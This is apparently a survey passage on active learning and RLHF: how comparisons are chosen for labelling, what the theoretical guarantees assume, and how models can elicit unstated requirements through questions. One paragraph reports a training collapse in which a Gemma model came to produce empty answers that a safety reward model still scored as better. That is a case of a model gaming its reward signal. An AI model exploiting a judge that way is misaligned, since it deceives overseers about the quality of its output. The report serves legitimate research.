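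The choice of acquisition function can decide whether there is any saving. *SmartHisto* counted how many labelled image tiles different methods needed to reach a set quality in outlining tissue on pathology slides. Query by committee needed 49, SmartHisto's own Bayesian method 53, random selection 60 and entropy-based uncertainty sampling 65. Two other methods did not reach that quality with all 122 available tiles. Entropy sampling may have done worse than random selection because it favoured ambiguous tissue, but differences of a few tiles on one dataset are weak evidence for this. The best method's saving over random selection, about a fifth, is far smaller than Google's factor of hundreds, though selection has more room to help when a class is as rare as clickbait.

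Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, found that none of four active learning methods reliably beat random selection for training classifiers to detect anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments. They started with 30 crowd-labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds, using entropy, BALD, a diversity method and BADGE. However, a language model had already filtered 277,902 comments down to the 25,974 about immigration, and the researchers had enriched their sample with hostile ones. The filter had done much of the searching for rare cases that an active learner would do on raw data. If most of the benefit of active learning comes from that search, this result is compatible with Google's.

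In the same study, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels for the whole filtered pool outperformed those trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. This raises the question of whether people should supply the training labels at all, though Hakimi and colleagues conclude that people remain essential for evaluation. On tasks like this one, an expert's time may be best spent checking the model on a good test set.

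Crowd workers also make mistakes and skip items. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, collected labels from nine or ten workers for each of 3,000 texts in three datasets. The workers' average accuracy ranged from 57% to 79%, and they declined to label 3 to 8% of the texts. None of the eight selection methods tested, which included random choice, was consistently the best. On news articles, three methods designed for labellers who make mistakes clearly beat those that assume correct answers, but their lead over random choice was not statistically significant. Methods that sent the same text to several people, which is impossible with only one expert, tended to do better than those that looked for the single best labeller.

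All of these experiments looked up answers that people had given earlier. Vaaras and colleagues point out that this assumes a person would give the same answers whatever sequence of cases they saw, although a monotonous or erratic sequence might tire them. Their own study comes closest to the comparison missing from Google's, because the same people labelled cases chosen in different ways. Six people labelled sensor recordings of infants' posture and movement, and another six labelled the emotional tone of speech in a neonatal ward. Half of each group were experts, here meaning people who had annotated such data before. Everyone labelled a random selection, a farthest-first selection and cases they picked themselves from a two-dimensional map of the data, with 360 or 400 labels per method for each task.

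On the infant recordings, models trained on one person's labels did best with farthest-first selection, followed by random selection. Self-chosen cases did worst by a wide margin, especially for posture, because some people explored only parts of the map and missed whole categories. On speech, experts' self-chosen cases did substantially better than both alternatives, while the three methods were about equal for non-experts. The speech test set had only 345 items, so that result needs repeating. Models trained on several people's pooled labels generally did best with self-chosen cases, once each person had supplied enough of them.

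Neither farthest-first selection nor the map adapted to the answers, so the study doesn't test uncertainty sampling or information gain with experts, but it does give a reason for caution about replacing random selection by default. Vaaras and colleagues ranked the methods by how often they led to poor models, missed rare classes or gave inconsistent sets of labels. Random selection had the lowest total risk score, at 105, against 110 for farthest-first and 126 for self-chosen cases. Who labelled the cases mattered more consistently than how they were chosen. With all the labels in use, models trained on experts' labels outperformed those trained on non-experts' labels on both kinds of data.

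## Does choosing comparisons actively beat choosing them at random?

Researchers have selected comparisons actively since they first applied RLHF to deep neural networks, but they still disagree about whether it helps. Active selection reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of ten in one 2026 study and by a factor of six in another, but gave no consistent reduction in a third. Much of the conflict arises because the studies compare active selection with different baselines and use each label differently. AI models supplied the preferences in all three, so none measured how much of an expert's time active selection would save.

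### Selection by disagreement, 2017–2022

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. To choose which pairs to show people, they fitted three reward models to different resamples of the comparisons, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and picked those on which the models' predictions varied most. They call this a "crude approximation" and would have preferred to rank queries by the expected value of the information each answer would provide.

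"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports tests that removed parts of its method one at a time to see which mattered. The tests used synthetic labels, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. Compared with choosing queries at random, choosing them by disagreement among its reward models helped on some tasks, made no significant difference on others, and sometimes made performance worse.

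Asking every question at the start of training hurt performance more clearly. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips didn't show. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played endless volleys. Asking questions throughout training therefore mattered more consistently than ranking them.

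Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, tested seven possible reasons for the mixed results, including query batch size, the acquisition function and the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Whether active selection beat random selection depended on how many preferences the task requires for a good reward model and how often the agent produces informative behaviour in it. If a few random comparisons are enough, active selection can't reduce the number by much. Clarke also notes that a 2018 follow-up to the original work left out active selection.

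Later experiments were also inconclusive. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that disagreement sampling helped with some simulated robot tasks, especially opening a drawer, but made no difference in others. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tried an ensemble of fine-tuned language models and found no benefit over random sampling. The ensemble's confidence poorly predicted its accuracy. On a synthetic dataset, the ensemble was only slightly more accurate where its members agreed.

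How much behaviour each query shows may matter more than which query the learner picks. In *LEMUR* (2026), a study of simulated control, choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger gave a modest gain over uniform sampling. The amount of behaviour in each query mattered much more. Christiano and colleagues had also found longer clips more helpful per comparison, and with very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. An expert who has to read a patient's history before comparing two sentences has the same problem.

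### Online updating and the choice of pair

The tenfold saving comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose reward model has 100 prediction heads and queries the pair of answers on which they vary most. They compared four ways of training the same language model:

| Procedure | Updates | Pair shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all choices | Two random answers from the starting model |
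| Periodic | Retraining after every 25,600 choices | Two random answers from the latest retrained model |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Two random answers out of 16 from the current model |
| Information-directed | After every 64 choices | The pair with the highest variance among 16 answers from the current model |

Earlier online algorithms tended to improve for a while and then collapse. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues added what they call an affirmative nudge. When training compares answer $Y$ with answer $Y'$, it changes the probability of $Y$ in proportion to

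$$p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that $Y$ would win and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Without $\epsilon$, an answer with a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15, so training raises the better answer more strongly than it lowers the worse one. The change prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate, which would have reduced performance.

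With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed procedure matched the offline procedure with 200,000. This tenfold gain combines the effects of online updating, the nudge and the choice of pair. The online and information-directed procedures differ mainly in which pair they show the judge, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of query choice. The information-directed procedure did better, but the paper shows this only as curves and doesn't give the number of choices saved.

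Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices under the information-directed procedure would match a billion in offline training, a 1,000-fold gain. They extrapolated this figure by fitting the formula $w(n) = 1 - 0.5(n/a)^{-b}$, where $n$ is the number of choices, to each procedure's win rate against the starting model, then extending the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 choices they had simulated. For the gain to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed procedure as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be only about 230-fold. The fitted curves also imply no advantage below roughly 3,000 choices. They may be unreliable at that end too, but 3,000 is already more than one specialist is likely to supply.

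The experiments simulated human choices using a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of answers, the simulator used the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the probability of preferring one over the other, then drew a choice at random according to that probability. The noise in the labels therefore exactly matched the learner's assumed model of choice, which a person's errors would not. The same simulator computed the win rates, so they show how well the language model's answers scored with the simulator, not whether people would prefer them.

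### Pairs with a large gap in quality

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested selection rules in a loop with five steps:

1. Thirty open-weight language models answer each prompt in a batch.
2. An epistemic neural network, which estimates its own uncertainty, predicts a reward and a margin of error for each answer.
3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty answers.
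4. A large language model scores both answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they follow instructions. The answer with the higher average wins.
5. The software retrains the reward network on all the comparisons so far.

Two new rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, look for pairs in which one answer is probably much better than the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, based on the top of one answer's confidence interval and the bottom of the other's. DRTS draws two random reward functions that fit the data, then pairs the best answer under one with the worst answer under the other.

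Suppose answer A has a predicted reward of 2 ± 0.5, B has 0 ± 0.5 and C has 0.5 ± 2. DeltaUCB picks A and C because A's reward could exceed C's by as much as 4, the largest possible gap of any pair. InfoMax, an existing rule based only on uncertainty, picks B and C because the probability that C beats B could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.95, the widest range of any pair.

Melikidze and colleagues used each rule's comparisons to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the untrained model in the DPO model's average score on four benchmarks and in the reward model's score on RewardBench 2. Differences of less than 0.008 in the benchmark average or 0.02 on RewardBench 2 could be noise.

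| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all thirty | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Small and large Qwen model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons outperformed models fine-tuned on 60,000 random ones, which is where the one-sixth figure comes from. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection. With two alternatives to DPO, random selection did very well, but only on large datasets.

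InfoMax, the rule closest to the textbook idea of asking about whatever is most uncertain, did worse than random selection for DPO. Melikidze and colleagues argue that reducing uncertainty is a different goal from producing good training data, and that DPO learns more from two answers that clearly differ in quality than from two of similar quality.

The method in the last row of the table takes one answer from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and one from a model with 32 billion, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It gave the best DPO results, which shows that the contrast can help even when nobody judges the answers. This is useful for teaching general quality, but such pairs contain little information about an individual expert. A tax lawyer would prefer the larger model's memo for the same reasons as everyone else, so the choice wouldn't show how the lawyer's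 standard differs from a colleague's. The sixfold saving may therefore not carry over to learning one professional's judgment.

### Random selection in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection while updating the language model throughout training. The experiments used four models with up to seven billion parameters, and judges ranging from a weak reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5. Both methods chose from answers that the current model had just generated.

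The active method first selects the prompts for which the model's answers have the highest entropy, meaning they vary the most. Among those prompts, it then selects the pairs of answers with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward, the quantity $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ that DPO uses in place of a reward model. A large difference means the model already ranks one answer well above the other. If the difference is 3, DPO weights the update by 0.95 when the judge disagrees with the ranking and by only 0.05 when the judge agrees. The method can therefore fix confident mistakes, but if the model's confident rankings are usually right, most of the labels will change it little.

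Active selection gave no consistent improvement over random selection. With GPT-5 as the judge, the model trained on random pairs beat the starting model in 54.7% of comparisons, and the model trained on actively selected pairs did so in 49.0%. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on prompts about harmlessness, random selection had the higher win rate for all three models tested, by between 3 and 19 percentage points. With a strong open-weight reward model as the judge, the two methods often performed about equally well.

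Active selection did seem to prevent some collapses, in which a model loses general ability while its win rate stays high. In one collapse, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model gradually stopped writing anything. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the judge, a reward model trained for safety, still scored them higher than the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time.

On the harmlessness prompts with this judge, random selection reduced Gemma's benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left it unchanged. However, each average covers only three runs. Given the standard deviation of 15.9 points under random selection, one run probably lost nearly 30 points and the other two almost nothing. With other data and another judge, a Llama model showed the reverse pattern, losing 9.4 points on average under active selection and gaining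 1.1 under random selection. In two more cases, accuracy fell by between 9 and 10 points under both methods. The evidence that active selection stabilises training is therefore weak.

Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection, at 181 seconds per cycle of querying and updating compared with 9. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify, but the extra computing matters less when the labels come from experts, whose time costs more. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari experiment cost about \$25 in computing and about \$36 for its 5,000 labels, assuming five hours of work at the US minimum wage. At \$150 an hour, the same five hours would cost \$750. A few extra minutes of computing would be worthwhile if they saved a specialist from answering even one unnecessary question, but the bigger problem is that active selection saved no questions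 in these experiments.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies use different baselines. Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold gain over offline training, whereas Oh and colleagues' random baseline already included online updating. A fairer comparison would use only the gap between Asghari and colleagues' online and information-directed procedures. That gap still favours active selection, so the baselines don't explain all of the difference.

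The studies also differ in whether the language model trains only on the labelled pairs, which may help explain their results. In DPO it does, so each pair has to be both informative and good training material. Asghari and colleagues use a separate reward model, which learns from the judge's choice on the most uncertain pair and then scores all 16 answers. The language model trains partly on that pair, but also on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, including answers to prompts that nobody has judged. The InfoMax results fit this explanation, since selecting for uncertainty hurt DPO but not the reward model. None of the three studies tested it directly, for instance by using the same queries with and without a separate reward model.

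*ActiveUltraFeedback* and *Random Is Hard to Beat* both favour pairs of answers with a large gap in reward, but they measure that gap differently. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a separate reward network predicts it, so the language model may have learned nothing about it yet. *Random Is Hard to Beat* uses the language model's own implicit reward, which is zero for every answer when training begins and grows as the model learns. Its rule therefore tends to pick pairs whose answers the model already scores differently. Entropy is a poor guide too, because high entropy may only mean that the model has many ways to phrase the same answer, not that it is unsure which answer a person would prefer.

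Researchers disagree on how large the gap should be, but their recommendations serve different goals. Zhao and Jun favour near-ties for predicting the winner of every pair. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which tested eight scoring rules on three language models, favours moderate differences for estimating a reward function. Melikidze and colleagues favour large differences to give DPO a strong training signal. A developer who wants to learn an expert's standard has a goal closer to the first two.

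The pool of candidate answers limits how much any rule for choosing comparisons can help. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible answers, while one model's answers to the same prompt are often of similar quality. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from the current model are already informative enough for random selection to work well. Model size probably explains less of the difference between the three studies' results, because they all used models of similar size, between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. Whether the results hold for much larger models is unknown.

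The measures of success also differ. Much of the average DPO gain in *ActiveUltraFeedback* comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers. Active selection with DRTS improved that score by 0.259, compared with 0.077 for random selection. The lead was much smaller on GSM8K, a set of maths problems with definite answers, where the gains were 0.055 and 0.024.

### What the theoretical guarantees assume

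Most guarantees for active preference learning bound the worst-case error, and the bound is typically proportional to $d/\sqrt{T}$, where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward and $T$ is the number of answers. With 1,000 features, and ignoring constants, the bound stays above 1 until the learner has a million answers, so it is no help to someone planning a few hundred questions.

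Zhao and Jun prove a bound that depends on the problem at hand. Suppose the learner must predict the winner of every pair in a fixed set. Let $z$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair, $\theta^*$ the true weights on those features, and $\lambda$ the share of questions that goes to each pair. The leading term in the number of answers is

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\max_{z} \frac{z^{\top}H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(z^{\top}\theta^*)^2}.$$

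Here $H(\lambda)$ is the average Fisher information per question. The numerator is the uncertainty about a pair's reward difference, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. The best plan gives more questions to pairs whose reward difference is uncertain relative to its size.

If the pairs share no features, $\rho^*$ is a sum with one term per pair. A pair with a true reward difference of 1 contributes about 5, and one with a difference of 0.1 contributes about 400, so near-ties can use up almost the whole budget. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that meets the same accuracy requirement on every problem of this kind. Ignoring logarithms and fixed constants, their leading term is within a factor of $1/(8\kappa)$ of this lower bound, where $\kappa = \sigma(B)(1-\sigma(B))$ and $B$ is the largest true reward difference. This factor is about 2.8 for $B = 3$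 and 19 for $B = 5$.

The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, that choices follow the assumed probability model, and that no pair is exactly tied. It also relies on asking the same question many times and getting independent answers, which one person is unlikely to give. After the adaptive stage, the algorithm repeats all of that stage's questions because its confidence bound doesn't hold for questions chosen in response to earlier answers. Zhao and Jun's simpler greedy rule avoids this procedure but isn't covered by the general bound.

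Guarantees for online training need further assumptions. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a bonus to DPO that steers the language model towards kinds of answers that past comparisons have hardly covered. For a pair with feature difference $\psi$, the bonus depends on

$$b = \beta\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi},$$

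where $V$ adds up the feature differences of past comparisons and $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence interval. If 99 comparisons have already varied one feature by a full unit and none has varied another, $b$ is ten times as large for the second feature, with the usual starting value of 1 for each.

Zhang and colleagues bound the regret, the total shortfall in the chance of winning compared with the best possible model. They assume Bradley–Terry choices, rewards that are linear in known features, and answers varied enough that every direction in the feature space keeps appearing. In practice, they take the features from the language model's internal representations and estimate $\beta$ from past data instead of using its theoretical value. Like the DeepMind team's prediction heads, the bonus can't steer questions towards distinctions missing from those representations.

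### Choices made by people

Experiments with human choices are more realistic but address narrower questions. Christiano and colleagues collected live judgments from contractors, who took three to five seconds per comparison and could also mark two clips as equal or impossible to compare. On most robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On one task they were better, because the contractors were told to prefer a robot that stood upright, which helped it learn. However, the comparison between active and random queries used only synthetic labels, so it doesn't show whether actively selected clips were harder for people to judge.

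Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule on a public Anthropic dataset of people's choices between AI assistants' answers. They selected 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule led to more accurate predictions of the remaining choices than random selection and four other active methods did. D-optimal design, which spreads questions across the features, did well early on and then stopped improving. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up later. Early accuracy matters most for an expert who will answer only a few dozen questions. The experiment used recorded choices, so it couldn't measure fatigue, refusals or the time each comparison took.

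Developers can also reduce the number of labels they need by choosing better prompts. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to estimate how much a person's preferences would vary across pairs of answers to the same prompt. A question like "Are you an AI assistant?" produces nearly identical answers and a weak training signal, while a request for help with hacking produces anything from a refusal to full instructions. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO update for a prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of this variance. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on the full UltraFeedback dataset. A language model produced that dataset's labels, although Guo and colleagues describe them as human annotations. The method also needs a reward model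 that already roughly predicts the relevant preferences, and developers rarely have one for a specialist's standards.

Online updating also creates a practical problem because it depends on when people answer. Christiano and colleagues attribute one robot's irregular progress to a contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule, and they suspect that uneven labelling concentrated some comparisons in a narrow range of situations. A professional who answers between appointments will be even less regular. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm updates after every 64 choices, so an expert who gave 40 answers would not trigger an update.

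## How can a model draw out requirements that an expert has not written down?

An expert comparing outputs can only react to what the model has already written, however well the model chooses the comparisons. One question asked before the model writes anything can settle more than dozens of comparisons afterwards, especially when the expert has left something out of the request because it seemed too obvious to mention.

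Suppose a lawyer gives a language model a forty-page supply agreement and asks for a summary. A client deciding whether to sign needs the unusual risks and the points worth negotiating. A litigator who suspects a breach needs the exact wording of the obligations and the notice periods. A company that wants to buy the supplier needs to know whether a change of ownership would let the customer end the agreement. A contract manager needs the dates and payments. The lawyer knows which of these summaries she wants, so it may not occur to her to tell the model.

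Researchers use the term "task ambiguity" for cases where more than one task fits what the user has told the model. Li and colleagues cite a study that found explicit feedback in up to 30% of ordinary chatbot conversations. The most common kind was rephrasing the last request, which made up about 35% of the cases.

Only some questions would change the content of the lawyer's summary. The answer to "Which side do you act for?" determines which clauses count as risks, and the answer to "Is the agreement already in force?" determines whether to include advice on negotiation. "Do you want bullet points?" affects only the layout, which she can fix herself, and "Should it be accurate?" is no use because the answer is obviously yes.

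Standard RLHF may discourage models from asking questions. Annotators usually compare single replies, so the model learns to answer from the prompt alone. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) cites earlier research that found a negative correlation between RLHF and a model's attempts to ask follow-up questions.

### GATE

Generative active task elicitation (GATE) puts a language model in charge of elicitation, which means drawing out what a person wants or knows. It belongs in the interactive, free-form corner of the map of task specification. Li and colleagues write its trade-off between effort ($C$) and disagreement ($A$) in full as minimising

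$$\mathbb{E}_{H_f}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{E}(H_f)}\big[\alpha\, C(s)+\beta\, A(f,\hat f(s))\big].$$

Here $f$ is how a user $H_f$ would decide each case, $\mathcal{E}$ is the questioning strategy, $s$ is the resulting transcript, and $\hat f(s)$ is a model that decides cases using the transcript. The two expectations average over users and over the conversations each might have.

For example, suppose the model gets 12% of the lawyer's decisions wrong after a five-minute interview and 8% wrong after a twenty-minute one. If she spends one minute on corrections for each percentage point of error, the interview and corrections take 17 minutes in total with the short interview and 28 with the long one, so the short interview is better. If she reuses the specification for ten contracts, she spends ten minutes per point. The totals become 125 and 100 minutes, so the long interview is better.

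Li and colleagues didn't optimise this objective directly. They gave every participant up to five minutes and compared how well the model then predicted that person's decisions. GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions, and its instructions allowed one of three question types:

| Question type | Example from the study | Equivalent for the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Generated case | Are you interested in this article on fusion cuisine? | Would you include this clause, which lets the supplier raise prices by 3% a year? |
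| Yes or no | Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness? | Should the summary cover terms that are standard in the industry? |
| Open-ended | What hobbies do you enjoy, and why? | Who will read the summary, and what will they decide? |

Early trials also allowed free conversation, but the model repeated itself or followed the user's last remark and lost track of the task. In the main study, participants couldn't ask the chatbot questions, which a lawyer would probably want to do.

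The study had 388 participants, mostly English-speaking users of the research platform Prolific, with 19 to 31 assigned to each combination of method and domain. The domains were recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which strings look like valid email addresses. Some computer science students joined the email task. After the elicitation, each participant judged a fixed test set of 16 articles, 28 moral scenarios or 54 addresses.

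In all three domains, Li and colleagues compared GATE with a paragraph of instructions that participants wrote. For articles, they added two baselines in which participants labelled real articles, chosen at random in one and drawn in turn from 15 clusters of similar articles in the other.

The main score used the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If it predicted "yes" with probability 0.8 and the person said "no", it scored 0.2. Li and colleagues measured the improvement minute by minute over a model with no information about the person, so a method scored higher if its predictions improved early.

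Open-ended questions significantly outperformed the baselines for articles and email addresses, and roughly matched written instructions for moral reasoning. Yes-or-no questions beat written instructions in all three domains, though not significantly in moral reasoning. Li and colleagues report that, across all question types, GATE beat written instructions in seven of ten comparisons on the time-weighted score and six of ten on the final score. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less so.

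One exception to this advantage was email addresses, where only generated cases did significantly better than no interaction. On a second measure, whether the model ranks a person's "yes" cases above their "no" cases, the gains were smaller and noisier, particularly for open-ended questions. Some of the main result may therefore come from better probability estimates, with less change in how the model ranks cases.

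The evidence that written instructions fall short is clearer. In the email task, predictions were slightly worse with written instructions than with none, though this may have been noise. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". People also overestimated how much they had covered. On a seven-point scale, those who wrote instructions about articles rated their coverage at 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For moral reasoning, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. A lawyer who writes a careful page of instructions may also overestimate how much it covers.

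The method doesn't seem to depend on GPT-4, which is now an old model. Li and colleagues got comparable results when they repeated some of the experiments with Mixtral, an open-weight model. Later studies have used newer models, but most replaced the people with simulated users. In Li and colleagues' own test of simulated users, language models playing invented characters ranked the elicitation methods much as people did for articles and email addresses, but not for moral reasoning. A lawyer's sense of which risks matter is probably closer to moral reasoning than to taste in articles, so results from simulated users should be treated with some caution.

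### Choosing questions by expected information gain

GATE simply tells the model to ask the most informative question. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, calculate which question that is. Their method repeats five steps:

1. The language model lists hypotheses about what the user wants.
2. It discards those that conflict with the user's earlier answers and gives the rest equal weight.
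3. It writes a varied set of multiple-choice questions.
4. For each question, it estimates how likely each answer would be if each hypothesis were true.
5. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

The formula is the same as for a committee of models, but with hypotheses about the user in place of committee members. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to the lawyer's four possible purposes: signing, a breach, an acquisition and contract management. The middle column below gives invented probabilities of a "yes" for each purpose, in that order.

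| Question | Probability of "yes" | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agreement already in force? | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Is the reader a lawyer? | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Do you want bullet points? | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Should it be accurate? | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule based only on how unpredictable the answer is would rank the question about bullet points above the one about whether the agreement is in force. Choudhury and colleagues point out that several earlier methods have this flaw because they assume that each hypothesis fully determines the answer.

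They tested the method on 20 Questions, with 100 targets in each of three categories and a second language model answering. Across all their set-ups, it raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask a good question. The results for GPT-4o show which parts mattered:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the next question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
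| Prompt to reason first, then ask | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Full method, but the model picks a question by its own judgment | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Full method, but scoring only how unpredictable the answer is | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Full method, but keeping hypotheses that conflict with earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |

GPT-4o often proposed hypotheses that earlier answers had ruled out. Without the filter, it did worse on animals and things than with plain prompting (last row). It was also poor at judging which of its own candidate questions was the most informative.

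Choudhury and colleagues' second test is closer to the lawyer's case, because her requirements are less definite than the name of an animal. The model asked each of 200 simulated users five questions about their taste in films, then recommended ten films for the user to rate. The full method still did best, but by a smaller margin, because plain prompting was a stronger baseline. Scoring questions only by how unpredictable their answers were did no better than plain prompting. The models in these experiments date from 2024, so current ones may ask better questions without such methods.

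A model can't search every possible question, so the calculation only finds the best of those the model generates. *BED-LLM*'s questions come from the language model, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which also uses information gain to play 20 Questions, scores at most fifteen candidates per turn. The model also considers only the hypotheses it generates. If none of them involves a bank that must approve the agreement, the calculation ignores the chance that a question about banks would reveal one. An open-ended question could reveal the bank, but nobody can list all its possible answers and give each a probability. Choudhury and colleagues use multiple choice largely to avoid that problem.

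### Training on whether the answers helped

Information gain rewards any question that separates two hypotheses, even if the lawyer would want the same summary under both. Andukuri and colleagues instead reward questions whose answers make a good final output more likely.

They start with everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak, and invented personas. GPT-4 sees both the request and the persona, and writes a personalised "gold" response. The model in training, Mistral 7B, sees only the request and has to question a Mixtral model that plays the persona. For each pair of request and persona it holds ten conversations of up to three turns. The software keeps the conversation $s$ with the highest value of

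$$\log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s),$$

the log-probability that the original, untrained model gives to the gold response $g$ after seeing the request $t$ and the conversation. If the lawyer's ideal summary scored −900 after a question about layout and −850 after one about its reader, the software would keep the second conversation. Training then makes the model more likely to ask such questions, and the cycle repeats with new requests and personas.

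After two cycles, the trained model's final responses beat the original model's on 72% of test tasks. Andukuri and colleagues ran a control in which the answers came from the wrong persona. The gold responses still became more likely over the cycles, but stayed much less likely than with the right persona. Some of the benefit therefore came from information that would help with almost anyone.

When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model only on the questions, it got worse at answering. They prevented this by also training it on its own responses to the conversations they had kept. Training it on the gold responses instead of its own led it to hallucinate, probably because the gold responses used facts about the persona that the conversation had never revealed.

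The gold response is hard to obtain for a real expert, because someone has to know the expert's preferences before the questioning begins. A law firm might use its finished summaries as gold responses if it had also kept the original requests. It would then not need a simulated persona to write them, but something would still have to answer the model's questions during training.

Several later projects continue this work. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) evaluates a question by the turns that could follow it. *TO-GATE* (2025) optimises whole conversations and also trains the model to summarise what it has learned. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) combines training with the information-gain approach by teaching a language model to imitate a Bayesian questioner.

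### Interviews about software requirements

Software engineers have to find out what a client needs before they build it. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) notes that many projects failed because of a poor understanding of what people needed, not because of a technical fault. Earlier evaluations often scored requirements that a model had produced in a single step, so *ReqElicitGym* provides a test environment for models that interview clients over several turns.

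*LLMREI* (2025) tested AI interviewers in 33 simulated interviews. They elicited up to 73.7% of the requirements and made about as many common interviewing mistakes as a human interviewer. Calculating that percentage requires a complete list of requirements, which an expert who has not written them down lacks. The paper recommends human interviewers for sensitive or complex cases, where personal dynamics help uncover what people leave unsaid.

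A model can also assist a human interviewer. In two controlled experiments, *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) compared follow-up questions written by GPT-4o with questions written by people. With minimal guidance, GPT-4o's questions were no worse in clarity, relevance or informativeness. When the prompt included common types of interviewer mistakes, GPT-4o's questions were better than the human-written ones. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) extends this idea by giving the model a structured store of interviewing experience to use when forming each question.

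A model can also look for unstated requirements in conversations that have already taken place. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) analysed twelve interviews from a cybersecurity operation. Its system, LENS, had an average F1 score of 84.4% for extracting stated requirements. F1 combines how many of the requirements it found with how many of its findings were right. LENS then inferred requirements that nobody had stated, for example from descriptions of tedious work. Domain experts thought an average of 75% of these could provide useful automation or save time.

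This is some of the most relevant evidence because real professionals judged requirements they had not articulated. But a useful suggestion is not necessarily a requirement, and a person may approve of a sensible one without ever having wanted it. The figure also doesn't measure how many unstated requirements LENS missed. Similarly, a model could read the lawyer's past emails with clients and suggest that she always wants the termination clauses first, which she could confirm or reject in a few seconds.

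### Interview methods from knowledge engineering

In the 1980s and 1990s, knowledge engineers interviewed specialists to build expert systems, programs that applied hand-written if-then rules. This was difficult because some of the specialists' knowledge was tacit, meaning that it showed in what they did but they couldn't fully put it into words. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes three of the main methods the engineers used.

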